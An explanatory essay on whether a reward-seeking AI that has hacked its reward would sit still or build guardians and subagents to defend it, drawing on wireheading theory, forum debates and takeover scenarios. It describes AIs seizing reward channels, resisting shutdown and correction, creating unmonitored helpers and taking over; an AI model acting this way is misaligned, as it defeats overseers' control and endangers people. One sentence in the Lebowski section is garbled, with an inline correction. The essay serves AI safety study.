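# Would a reward-seeking AI that sits still build other systems to defend its reward?

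## Reward-seeking AI and the claim that it would stop once its reward is secure

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by scoring its actions. The score is called the reward, and over many rounds the training process adjusts the agent to earn more of it. For a game-playing program, the reward may be the game score. For a language model that writes code, it may be the number of tests the code passes plus a grade from a second model. Developers choose the reward to represent a job they want done, but AI safety researchers have long worried that a system could come to pursue the reward for its own sake. Such a system is called a reward-seeker. A capable one might seize control of whatever produces the reward, set the reward as high as it goes, and have nothing further to do.

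People disagree about whether a reward-seeking AI would be harmless once its reward is secure. It might sit still permanently, or it might build other systems to protect its reward, and those systems could remain active. Researchers have written a good deal about how an AI might seize its reward but very little about how it might guard it, so most of the reasoning about guarding draws on formal results about simpler agents and on arguments from internet forums.

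### Two ways to get reward without doing the job

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between an agent that is good at collecting reward and the "reward process" that provides it. The reward process usually includes sensors, a program (the reward function) that turns sensor readings into a number, and sometimes a way for people to revise that program. At each time step t, the agent acts and the reward function outputs a reward R_t. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of these rewards. In the paper's running example, an agent pushes objects around a grid, and R_t is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks.

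An agent can exploit a reward function that its designer wrote badly. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) points out that a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will soon turn in circles. That robot's program still works as written, whereas in wireheading the agent takes control of the reward process itself. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess agent that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one alters its sensors so that they report the maximum reward whatever happens in the game. The term "wireheading" comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats stimulated their own pleasure centres through an electrode so much that they neglected food and sleep.

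Many writers use "reward hacking" both for exploiting a flawed reward, as the circling robot does, and for tampering with the reward itself, or wireheading. The difference matters here because the robot must keep circling to get its reward, whereas a wireheaded agent's reward now depends only on things that could undo the tampering.

In a hypothetical example, an AI runs the heating and cooling of a large building. Its reward is the reading of one sensor, scaled so that 1 means every room is at the right temperature and 0 means none is. The AI finds a way to fix the reading at 1, so it now stays there even if the rooms get far too cold or hot.

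### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked whether an ideally rational agent would do this. They modelled their agent on AIXI, an idealized mathematical learner that weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. No computer can run AIXI, but we can still reason about what it would choose.

The agent then gets a device called the delusion box, which sits between it and the world. Observations from the world pass through the box, and the agent receives whatever comes out. The box runs a small program that the agent writes, so each action has two parts, an ordinary act on the world and an instruction to the box. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. But the reward, a number between 0 and 1, is part of the observation, so the agent can program the box to replace it with 1 at every step.

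The agent does not know at first that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to that, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box if there is one, a figure below 1. The comparison per step then runs as follows:

- Using the box is worth at least P × 1.
- Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1. The last term is generous, since it supposes perfect reward in any world without a box.

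The first quantity overtakes the second once P > 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that averages 0.5 by honest work switches, at the latest, when its confidence in the box, P, passes two-thirds. For an agent that averages 0.9, the threshold is about 91 per cent. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restated the argument and added that exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1, so the agent ends up using the box. Hibbard also noted that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves call them "statements" and "arguments".

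An agent using the delusion box has to overwrite only its reward, so it still sees the world and reasons about it. Ring and Orseau think the comparison with human drug use fails for this reason. In the first version of their model, the agent is also immortal. Nothing can switch it off or change its code, and it risks nothing by deluding itself. An agent that seeks knowledge, however, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

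### The Lebowski theorem and the safety valve

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach used this sort of reasoning to reach an optimistic conclusion, tweeting that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". Bach was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that fixates on making paperclips. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog, describes the tweet as tongue-in-cheek. The claim is named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski* and is not a proven theorem.

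The forum post *The Lebowski Theorem* sets out the argument behind the joke. Suppose an AI's goal is to maximise smiles, which it counts through cameras. It could convert the solar system into tiny smiling faces, or it could tamper with the count by showing the cameras a picture of a smile or raising the counter directly. Tampering is faster and less likely to fail, so the AI does that, and a similar shortcut exists for any other imaginable catastrophe. The usual rebuttal is that a sophisticated AI would know that tampering doesn't achieve its goal. That is true of an AI whose goal is a certain state of the world (a utility function, in the jargon), but not of one that wants the signal itself.

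A commenter under the post made what seems to me-free readers of the model the more damaging point.

 

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should read "A commenter under the post made a more damaging point."]

The words "bother" and "harder" assume an AI that avoids effort, but Ring and Orseau's agent has no penalty for effort. The easy hack comes first because it is quick, but its ease gives the agent no reason to forgo a second, more laborious project that would raise its expected reward even slightly.

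David Manheim used the idea more carefully in a September 2019 forum post titled *Hackable Rewards as a Safety Valve?* He was responding to new DeepMind research, probably the work behind *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, which looks for ways to build agents with no incentive to interfere with their reward. Manheim argued that a developing AI system is far more likely to tamper with its own reward than to find a less direct way of manipulating the world. Once it can tamper, it has no use for greater intelligence, so the weakness acts as at least a mild safety valve. Research that prevents too much of this tampering might let systems reach human-level intelligence when they would otherwise have stalled, and moderate progress in safety could then be more dangerous than very little. Manheim had fairly high confidence in the first step of this argument and called the last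 the most speculative.

Two proposals from 2026 are related to the hope that a reward-seeking AI would stop once its reward is secure. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, from March, names reward-seeking as the most notable example of an unintended motive that developers could satisfy with few resources. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes steering reward hacking into a benign form of reward-seeking, which developers could then satiate. Both proposals are for developers who still control the reward and can provide it, so an AI that has seized its reward is a harder case.

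### A hacked reward has to last

The sensor in the building cannot read higher than 1. But an agent of Ring and Orseau's kind adds up its rewards over many future steps, and when every step gives a reward of 1, the total is the number of steps for which the reading holds. A technician could repair the sensor, or the owners could cut the power or retrain the AI. The AI can gain more reward only by preventing such interventions.

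Ring and Orseau reach much the same conclusion in the second half of their paper, where they drop the assumption that the agent is immortal. The agent's code now sits inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They compare the reward-maximising agent with a "survival agent", which scores 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 if not. In the special case they work through, the only change the environment can make is to turn the agent into a "simpleton" that repeats one action for ever and sets the box's output to 0. The optimal agent keeps the box at 1 as long as its code is intact, so a reward below 1 means that the simpleton has replaced it. The two agents therefore score the same at every step and have the same optimal behaviour.

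This result is about an agent that already knows its environment perfectly and can change in only one way. The extension to real systems "under reasonable circumstances" is the authors' judgement. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 conference paper, describes the same logic in reverse order. In its account, an agent that took over the world and neutralised every intelligent threat, including people, could then keep its reward at the maximum for the rest of its life.

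Much of the disagreement depends on how far ahead the AI cares about its reward, which Bach's one-liner doesn't specify. A sensor that stays fixed for an hour may be enough for an AI that cares only about its current task, but an hour is almost nothing if it cares about the next fifty years.

From here on, "the core" means the AI whose reading is fixed at 1, which may do next to nothing. A guardian is any system the core builds or recruits to keep the reading there, such as a program that watches the sensor's wiring and power supply. A guardian is also a subagent if it pursues goals of its own on the core's behalf while the core continues to exist. A successor is a system that takes over another's role, such as a new guardian that the first one built as its replacement. A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* already described the idea of a guardian, writing that an AI that merely hacks its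 reward gets switched off within days, but one that makes another AI to maximise that reward could stay at the maximum until the sun burns out.

### Whether training produces reward-seekers at all

Ring and Orseau's agent is designed to seek reward, since the equation that picks its actions includes reward. Developers of today's models instead train a neural network on reward and then have to find out what it seeks.

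*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both saw reward hacking in training runs. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) found that two small models inflated their own grades when those grades set their reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) observes that most cases in the literature are benign, but argues that sufficiently capable AIs pursuing a fixed objective would tend towards catastrophe. Some of this evidence is suggestive, but cheating does not establish a desire for reward, because a model with only a habit of hard-coding test answers would cheat too.

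Alex Mallen makes the fullest recent case for taking the desire seriously in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026). It builds on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), which starts from the fact that training strengthens whatever patterns in a network lead to rewarded behaviour. Several different motives would produce such behaviour. A patchwork of narrow habits might score highly. A schemer wants something else, such as long-term power, and performs well because that gets it deployed. Fitness-seekers want to do well in training, or to be selected, for its own sake. Mallen finds them plausible because they have a single goal that applies everywhere and, unlike schemers, they need no extra reasoning about why a good score is useful.

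Reward-seekers are one kind of fitness-seeker. The classic reward-seeker wants high reward on the current episode, the set of actions that share a reward. Another kind cares only about the reward credited to each individual action. An influence-seeker wants developers to deploy it and will give up reward to make that happen. Mallen describes an "honest test" that could distinguish reward-seekers from influence-seekers, in which developers truthfully offer the AI control of its own training inside a sealed container. In theory, a reward-seeker would set its reward to the maximum, while an influence-seeker would behave well to avoid revealing its goal.

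How far ahead a reward-seeker cares depends on what it treats as an episode. If the episode is short, it may not care what happens after it has secured its reward, which supports Bach's claim that it would then stop. Mallen thinks a takeover becomes a much more plausible way to score well if the AI treats its whole deployment as one long episode. Mallen sees signs of reward-seeking variants in some current models, yet calls it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise.

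Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022) that training on reward should not be expected to produce reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would, for example, choose reward and no pizza over pizza and no reward. Reward strengthens the computations in the network that led to an action. A robot rewarded for collecting rubbish may therefore end up with a circuit that grabs rubbish on sight, and with no representation of reward. A note from 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the odds of actions directly and do not plan with a learned model of the world.

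*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that narrow habits serve a system badly in unfamiliar training tasks. If the system already knows which actions would score well in those tasks, each one pushes it towards a more general motive, such as reward-seeking. But the post also acknowledges that a few narrow motives may be enough if developers use only a few reward functions, and that many current models probably finish training without ever trying the hacks that would have scored well.

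Turner's objection therefore leaves reward-seeking AI possible but unproven. It counts against the claim that an AI would stop once its reward is secure as much as against the fear that it would build other systems to defend that reward. The rubbish-collecting robot has no reason to defend a sensor fixed at 1 or to stop working because of it.

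## Why an AI that sits still might build others to defend it

Suppose that training has produced an AI that wants reward, and that this AI has fixed the building's sensor at 1. The argument that it would then build guardians has four steps:

1. The core can still lose its reward.
2. The core cares about losing it.
3. Defending the reward in person would be costly for the core, or impossible.
4. The core therefore builds something that can act for it.

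Formal results support the idea that a hacked reward is worth protecting. Only informal reasoning supports the idea that an AI would delegate that protection to other systems, and this idea fails for some kinds of AI.

### From a fixed sensor to a guardian

An AI that could not tamper with its reward during training may still do so later. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how such an AI could work out that its past rewards came from a particular mechanism, and then behave very differently once it can reach that mechanism. The mechanism would still be vulnerable afterwards, because the building's owners could repair the sensor or cut its power.

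In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra treats seizing the reward and defending it as one strategy. In Cotra's scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on human feedback, then has many copies of it do scientific research. As people lose control of the copies, Alex's best route to high reward is to take control of its rewards and stop anyone from taking that control back. The scenario assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can and takes only basic precautions. Cotra thinks this exact scenario is very unlikely but expects its main conclusions to hold in more realistic cases.

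The core's stake in the future can be written as a sum. Once the reading stays at 1 whatever the core does, every action earns the same reward at the present step. Actions still differ in their effect on later steps. If S(k) is the chance that the reading is still at 1 after k steps, the core's expected total over the next H steps is:

S(1) + S(2) + … + S(H)

Anything that raises these chances is valuable to the core, and how valuable depends on H, the number of steps the core cares about.

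An AI's reason to preserve itself also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. The sensor runs from 0 to 1, so an AI that gets nothing after a shutdown loses reward it could have had. In an older forum debate about reward buttons, one participant described a button that only relieves a pain or an itch. If the best possible reward is 0, and an agent that no longer exists also scores 0, the agent has no reason to preserve itself, though it would still have a reason to stop anyone from bringing the pain back.

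Whether the core can defend itself depends on where the tampering took place. A planner chooses between actions by comparing the rewards it predicts for them. If the AI has rewritten its own evaluation so that every input returns the largest possible number, all plans score the same and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. Early versions of EURISKO, a self-modifying program from around 1980, reportedly had this problem until its maintainer prevented the program from changing its reward function.

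After fixing an outside sensor, the AI in the building can still predict what a visiting technician would do to its reading, just as Ring and Orseau's agent still sees the world after it has overwritten its reward. A core of this kind could defend itself. If it sits still, it does so because it has found an arrangement that is safer or takes less effort, which might be using guardians.

### Wei Dai and his critics

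The fullest discussion of these points is in the comments under David Manheim's safety-valve post. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, doubted the safety-valve idea. Dai wrote that once a superintelligent AI had hacked its reward function, it would probably want to protect itself and the hacked signal from outside tampering, including attempts by its operators to shut it down. To Dai, the only sure way to do this seemed to be to take over the universe and leave no other agents in it "except ones aligned to this AI". Dai did not discuss that exception further, but it would include systems built to guard the AI's reward.

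Dai also considered an AI with no wish to protect itself. Its builder would shut it down and try another design, which would probably still be unsafe. So the valve gives little safety in either case. Going from protecting a signal to taking over the universe is a long step that needs its own argument, but the motive for some protection does not depend on that argument.

Another commenter replied that the AI could more easily alter its own "expectation operator", the part that computes its forecasts, so that it predicted a 100 per cent chance of survival. The commenter suggested that an AI willing to fake its reward has no reason not to fake its forecasts too. The commenter also agreed that the builder would probably try another design. In the best case, the commenter wrote, builders would keep making wireheading harder until an AI killed its builder and then wireheaded itself, hopefully without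 killing everyone else.

Dai answered that it is very easy to build an AI that would not do this. The AI only has to use its current expectation operator when it decides whether to change that operator. Suppose the AI in the building puts the chance of losing its reading this year at 1 per cent and considers editing that estimate to zero. By its current estimate, the technician would be just as likely to come after the edit as before, but the AI would have stopped preparing for the visit. The edit would therefore bring no gain in expected reward and probably a loss.

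The critic asked why the same reasoning would not also stop an AI from tampering with its reward. Dai answered by distinguishing a utility function from a reward signal. An AI whose utility function counts paperclips could change that function to return the highest possible number. It declines because its current function gives a low score to a future with few paperclips. A reward-maximiser has no such function and judges actions only by how much reward they will bring. Hacking the source of the reward would bring a very large amount, and taking over the universe so that nobody can change the source back would bring even more.

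A formal result resembles Dai's reply. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work from 2016 by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter on agents that can rewrite their own utility functions. This ability is harmless in an agent that judges possible futures by its current function. It is dangerous in a "hedonistic" agent, which judges each future by the function it would have then and so gains from adopting one that is easy to satisfy. An agent that ignores such changes is indifferent to them and may end up making one. These proofs concern utility functions, not forecasts, so they support Dai only by analogy.

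*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives a small example, a simulated agent that earns 2 for every petrol car it builds and 1 for every electric car. One of its actions changes the value of electric cars without reducing output. If the new value is below 2, the agent will keep building petrol cars, so the change makes no difference. At exactly 2, it might build either kind. Electric cars are worth less by the original values, so the agent avoids the action.

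Dai's critic then gave the example of a robot that gets reward for blue pixels in its camera. If the robot held a blue screen in front of the lens, it would try to minimise the chance of someone taking the screen away, and the critic accepted that Dai's argument applies here. But the robot might instead alter its pixel-counting code so that the code always returns a large number. After that, the critic wrote, the robot "no longer has any reason to worry about the rest of the ...". The robot might even do this by accident, because it could notice that reward goes along with a large number at some point in a running program and change the number without realising that the program is itself.

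By the end the two were close to agreement. Dai's argument covers an AI that seizes a reward channel outside itself and keeps reasoning normally. It does not rule out an AI that damages its own reasoning by mistake. Dai also said that such an AI is easy to *build*, but developers do not build the evaluation inside a neural network by hand, so a trained system might judge changes to itself by its current forecasts only some of the time.

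### An AI that destroys itself and leaves a subagent behind

Another comment under the same post describes a guardian most clearly. The commenter imagined an AI that had learned in training to maximise the electric current in a certain wire, because that current had reliably accompanied reward. Its best long-term plan is to take over the universe, store all the energy and gradually turn it into electricity. A sufficiently short-sighted AI might prefer to apply a high voltage to itself at once, which would wreck it.

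The commenter then changed the order in which the AI gains its abilities. In the new version, the AI can write any code it likes to an external computer, and understands how to design AI systems, before it can modify itself. It creates a subagent that cares about the current in the first AI's wire and can pursue that goal without destroying itself. Even if the first AI then burns out its own circuits, the subagent will "dig the fried circuit boards out the trashcan" and devote all the resources it can get to protecting and powering them. The commenter concluded that AIs prone to wireheading are only slightly less likely than others to kill everyone.

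This AI's goal is for current to flow in a wire, whether or not anyone is there to receive it as reward, so its own destruction would not affect that goal as long as the current continued. An AI that counts only the reward it receives would gain nothing from the current once it was destroyed. Its guardians would have to keep it running as well as keep its reading high.

The motives in the scenario are also hard to reconcile. The commenter expects an AI that cares only about the near future to destroy itself, but such an AI has little reason to arrange long-term protection. The scenario makes more sense if the AI destroys itself by mistake after building the subagent, or if it built the subagent for some quick gain and the subagent kept running. In the second case, the subagent could provide long-term protection even though the AI never planned for the long term.

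### Reasons to delegate, and when

A core that can still plan has practical reasons to hand the work of defense to guardians. Threats to the sensor might arise at the power company, in the owners' office and in the developer's laboratory on the same day, and guardians can be in all of these places at once. They can also react faster, since a small program at the circuit breaker can respond to a power cut before a large model has finished processing it. And a guardian that operates far from the core draws less attention to the core than the core would by acting openly.

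Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that, with as little as an internet connection, there exist policies by which an agent would create "countless unnoticed and unmonitored helpers". In an example they call crude, one helper buys, steals or builds a robot and programs it to replace the human operator and give the original agent a high reward. The helper in this example seizes the reward, and it could then go on to guard it. Their argument is that such policies exist for an idealised agent with enough options, and it does not show that a particular system would find one.

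The case for delegation is strongest when the AI expects to stop planning, which may be because the hack will disable its planner, or because it expects its hardware to fail and still cares what happens to the reward signal afterwards. Before the hack, the AI can use its present estimates to compare a future in which it goes quiet with nothing on guard to one in which guardians are already at work. It should prefer the guarded future for the same reason that Dai's AI declines to edit its forecasts. By its present estimates, it counts the technician's visit as a loss even if it will be unable to notice the visit when it happens.

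An AI whose hack disables its planner therefore has to build its guardians first, because afterwards it will have neither the ability nor the motive. An AI that can rewrite itself before it has learned to design other systems may break itself and leave no guardians behind. The commenter's scenario requires the AI to learn to design other systems before it can rewrite itself. If the AI has only tampered with an outside sensor, it can still build guardians later, but the sensor's reading is unprotected until then.

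### What else the core could do

Building guardians is only one way for the core to keep the reading at 1. It could instead seal the sensor, the computer and a power source inside a vault. A vault has no goals, so it cannot turn against its owner, but it also cannot respond to anything. Its parts wear out, and people who want to open it can keep trying new methods while its defences stay the same.

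Simple automation goes a little further. A script can restart a failed pump, and a backup generator can start when the mains supply fails. These are guardians in the broad sense but not subagents, since they pursue no goals of their own. They handle the failures their designer foresaw well, but a generator can't respond to a court order to demolish the building. A system that could would need to understand people and make plans.

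Instead of building anything, the core could stay alert and plan its own defense, without having to trust another system. This is a serious alternative for a core that has only fixed an outside sensor, and it might be the best one if the core doubts that it can build a reliable guardian. But the core would have to keep its planner intact and do all the defending from wherever its hardware is. Once it starts instructing other machines, staying alert differs from delegating only in degree.

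In the older forum debate, one participant argued that wiping out humanity would be needless trouble, because an AI could load its reward button and a large battery onto a spaceship, discard most of itself and press the button in intergalactic space, where nobody would bother it. An opponent replied that the people left behind had already built one superintelligence and might build others, which could come after the button. The proposal's defender pointed out that the AI would have to compare the chance of losing the button after leaving with the chance of losing it in a fight. The opponent thought the fight would be very one-sided, and they did not settle the matter. Flight also requires a ship that can steer and repair itself for a very long time, so what remains of the AI may need guardians on board anyway.

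Finally, the core could leave its protection to people. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider giving an AI what it wants when that takes few resources, as long as they have not caught it behaving dangerously, because refusing would needlessly make a cooperative situation adversarial. An AI that has little chance of holding its reward by force might do best to accept such an offer. But an AI that has already tampered with its sensor needs people, and later their successors, to overlook the tampering. In Cotra's scenario, the easiest response for a company that stops an attempted seizure is to give the AI a large negative reward. If the core expects that response, it will consider human protection less secure than a system it built itself.

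### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. They show what the choice depends on and are not estimates of any real risk.

Let the hazard rate, h, be the chance per year that the core loses its reward. If h stays constant, the chance that the reward lasts 100 years is (1 − h)^100. For a vault with a hazard rate of 1 per cent, that chance is 37 per cent.

In this example, guardians cut the risk from outside to 0.1 per cent a year, but they might turn on the core. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that systems an agent creates can cause it problems if they become too powerful and do not share its goals. The hazard rate with guardians is roughly the reduced outside risk plus the risk that they turn.

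| Arrangement | Hazard rate per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Expected years of full reward out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault alone | 1% | 37% | 63 |
| Vault with guardians that turn at 0.05% a year | 0.15% | 86% | 93 |
| Vault with guardians that turn at 2% a year | 2.1% | 12% | 41 |

The guardians are worth having if they turn against the core at a rate below 0.9 per cent a year, the amount by which they reduce the outside risk. Above that rate, the core does better with the vault alone, however good the guardians are at keeping people out. A core facing more outside risk can accept less reliable guardians. If the vault alone failed at 10 per cent a year, even the guardians that turn at 2 per cent would be a large improvement.

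Building guardians may also be risky, since someone might notice and shut the core down. Suppose the core would lose everything if discovered. With the more reliable guardians, a core that cares about the full 100 years could accept a one-off discovery risk of nearly a third and still expect more reward than from the vault alone. A core that cares about only one year could accept a risk of less than 1 per cent. For a core that cares about only the next hour, the guardians improve its chances by about one in a million, so almost any risk or effort would outweigh the benefit.

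Real hazard rates would not stay constant. The danger from people might be greatest just after the hack and fall later, or it might rise as others built more capable AI. Guardians could also become less reliable as they aged or replaced themselves, in which case the 86 per cent figure would be too high.

### AIs that would not delegate

An AI is myopic if it cares only about the near future, such as its current task. The last figures in the illustration show why such an AI would seldom build a lasting guardian. Cohen and colleagues list myopia among recent approaches to preventing agents from intervening in their own reward, though they have concerns about it. A myopic AI might still start a helper to protect its reading until the end of the task. Whether the helper then stops depends on how the AI built it, and a myopic AI has no reason to make sure that it does.

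An AI that has altered its own forecasts, as Dai's critic proposed, would not build guardians either. If it believes its reward is certain to last, every S(k) equals 1 and no guardian can raise the sum. The order of events matters here too, because any guardians the AI built before the alteration would still be there.

In a more extreme version from the older forum debate, one participant suggested that an AI able to tamper with its reward could also tamper with its clock, or with whatever adds up reward over time. It could then give itself the equivalent of an endless run of reward in an instant and have nothing left to protect. Whether this would tempt an AI depends on the distinction Dai drew. The AI may well want to change the running total if that total is part of the world it is trying to influence. But if the AI judges its options by its own count of future rewards, the change gains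 it nothing by that count.

Some reward-seekers might care only about the reward for each individual action. Once the sensor is fixed to report 1, such an AI gets the same reward for building a guardian as for doing nothing, so it has no reason to prefer either. A habit left over from training or a request from another system could then determine what it does. An AI that counts reward to every copy of itself, including copies that will run next year, has far more reward to protect and could expect those copies to help.

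## What goal a guardian would be given and whether the core could rely on it

A core that builds a guardian has to give it a goal. The core can't simply copy its own goal, because in the guardian "my reward should be high" would refer to the guardian's reward, so it has to state the goal in some other way. It also has to consider whether the guardian really has that goal, and what a guardian strong enough to keep people out might do to the core.

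### A signal and a state of the world

Wei Dai and his critic discussed a robot that gets reward for blue pixels in its camera, and later comments in the same thread compare two versions of it. The first has a utility function. It models the world, counts the blue things in the model and acts to raise that count. Holding a blue screen in front of its lens would hardly change the count, so it has no particular reason to do it. The second version maximises a signal, the number of blue pixels its camera reports, so the screen is an excellent solution for it.

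The first robot picks the plan with the highest expected U(w), where w is the state of the world that the plan leads to. The second picks the plan with the highest expected r₁ + r₂ + …, where each r is a number that arrives from outside. U is part of the first robot, which has no reason to change it, as Dai pointed out. The second robot does not know in advance what reward a given state of the world will bring, so it has to learn the rule from experience. That rule is part of its environment, and the robot can alter it like any other part.

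*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats reward-seeking as a special case of maximizing utility, in which the utility function depends only on the last reward received. On that view, the two robots differ in what their utility functions refer to. One refers to blue objects anywhere, and the other to a single input of a single machine. This matters once a robot makes something to act for it, because "more blue pixels in my camera" refers to a different camera in each robot, while "more blue objects" means the same thing in all of them.

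The core in the building therefore cannot give a guardian its own goal word for word. A useful guardian must have a goal about the reading that reaches the core, which is outside the guardian. So a core whose goal is only about its own input creates a system whose goal is about the outside world. Such a goal gives the guardian no reason to lose interest in the world once the core's signal is fixed, and the hope that a reward-seeker will stop depends on that loss of interest.

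### Four guardians for the same sensor

The four designs that follow are illustrations, but most of their failures have precedents in published arguments and experiments.

The simplest guardian is a copy of the core. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) illustrates how this can go wrong with a paperclip-making AI that builds a more capable AI with the same objective. The objective credits each system only with the clips it makes itself, so the two compete for resources, and the newer one can raise its output by eliminating its maker. Even an exact copy would be a competitor. Salib expects such self-referential goals to be the norm, because training has to reward a system for what it does itself. A signal that went up whenever anyone made a paperclip would teach it very little.

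A copy of the core would likewise want its own reading at 1. It might help the core as part of a bargain, but its goal does not include the core's reading. The core could wire both of them to the same sensor, which resembles a case Salib considers, where two AIs optimise a single function on the same hardware. Both would then lose if a technician repaired the sensor, so both would have a reason to prevent it. But the wire branches after the sensor, and the copy needs only the branch that runs to itself. A copy would be a natural ally only for an AI whose goal counts reward to all its copies.

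Alternatively, the core could reward a guardian with, say, one point for every hour that the sensor reads 1. The core would then be in the position its own developers were in. If the guardian comes to seek the points, it may seize the mechanism that awards them, after which its points would no longer depend on the sensor. It would also have its own reward signal to protect, including from the core, which can stop awarding points.

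If the guardian does not come to want the points, the core has to find out what it does want. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys and rewarded it only for the chests. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. They then put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were now worthless. A guardian trained against intruders who always came through the server-room door might similarly end up caring about the door.

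A third design directly gives the guardian the outward goal of keeping that sensor at 1. This guardian has no reward of its own to hack, but the wording of its goal may leave the core unprotected. The sensor can read 1 with the core switched off. The core's hardware draws power, breaks down and gives the owners a reason to visit, so a guardian whose goal mentions only the sensor might find it easier to maintain the reading without the core. Adding "and the core receives the reading" helps, but the guardian then has to decide what counts as the core. A tiny program that stores the number 1 would be much easier to protect than a large model. Whether the core would accept that program's survival as its own depends on the details of its goals, and a trained network may not have goals precise enough to settle the question.

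A guardian with a goal of this kind would also never quite finish, because it can always slightly increase the certainty that the reading will stay at 1. In another of Salib's examples, an AI told to clean the dust from exactly one room might consume a large share of the world's resources rechecking its work to rule out any error.

The fourth design avoids this by giving the guardian a limited task and fixed rules. It restarts failed pumps, switches to backup power, keeps the sensor cabinet locked, makes no copies of itself and deletes itself after thirty days. In a forum discussion of Salib's paper, one commenter similarly suggested that an AI that wants help but fears its helpers could use copies that last only for a short time or a single task and never copy themselves. The commenter conceded that this carried some risk but thought an AI under pressure would probably accept it.

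Like simple automation, this guardian fails by doing too little. Suppose the owners leave the old sensor alone, install a new one beside it and connect the core to that. The guardian has followed every rule and the old sensor still reads 1, but the core has lost its reward. The core could add a rule against rewiring, but the owners need only one method that the rules don't cover. If the core instead lets the guardian use its judgement in unforeseen cases, the guardian again has the open-ended goal of the third design. The deletion date is also a problem, because something has to build a replacement every thirty days. If the core does it, the core is not sitting still. If the guardians do it, the guarding continues indefinitely, even though each guardian is temporary.

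### Whether a guardian would keep its goal

Suppose the core chooses the outward goal and words it well. A capable guardian may be able to rewrite its own program, so the core needs to know whether the goal would survive such a rewrite. Everitt and colleagues answer this formally for three types of idealised agent. Of the two discussed earlier, the hedonistic agent gains from adopting a function that is easy to satisfy, and the ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes. The third, the realistic agent, judges the future by its present function and also predicts that a rewritten version of itself will act differently.

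| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later actions to come from | Response to rewriting itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it will have then | Either program | Seeks it | Comes to care only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its present function | Its present program | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present function | The rewritten program | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

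One proof shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal program, every program it later adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function. The agent does not install a program that would act worse later, because doing so would lower its current expected score. It can still make harmless changes, such as ones that save computing time. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do, which a real system would have to learn.

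The hedonistic agent behaves very differently. In the paper's example, an AI that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Its only remaining task is to prevent anyone from changing the function back. The authors call this a survival agent and warn that it could be hard to stop, noting that computer viruses are very simple survival agents. But they also describe a more benign possibility, that the agent doesn't care whether people shut it down, and they leave open which conditions lead to each outcome.

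A core that wants a dependable guardian should therefore build a realistic one. Even then, the theorem covers only changes to the agent's function, not to its input. According to a footnote, the result does not rule out the chess agent altering the chessboard program so that it gives high reward without a win. A guardian with the goal "my monitor shows the sensor at 1" could fake the monitor's reading in the same way. The core therefore has to define the goal by the sensor itself, even though the guardian can observe the sensor only through instruments.

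The risk in the last column of the table is a bigger problem for the core. A realistic agent resists anyone who tries to change its function, including its maker. This keeps the guardian's goal from decaying, but it may also stop the core from correcting mistakes in it. If the core discovers that it should have included its own survival in that goal, the guardian will judge the amendment by the goal it already has and may refuse it.

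Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* extends this reasoning from programs that an agent rewrites to systems that it builds. Holtman treats subagents, successors, people and the weather alike as physical processes that an agent can influence. The agent's current function scores whatever a successor would do, so the agent has an incentive not to create a successor whose function is "materially different", meaning that the successor would act in ways that no longer maximise the original function.

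This test is about actions, so a guardian can fail it even if its function has the same wording as the core's. A plain copy of the core would fail if it spent its efforts on its own reading. A guardian with an outward goal could pass, because its actions might raise the core's reward even though its function differs from the core's. Such a guardian has a reason to give its own goal to any replacement it builds. Holtman's function, like the first blue-pixel robot's, scores changes in the world, and the paper assumes that the agent's sensors work properly.

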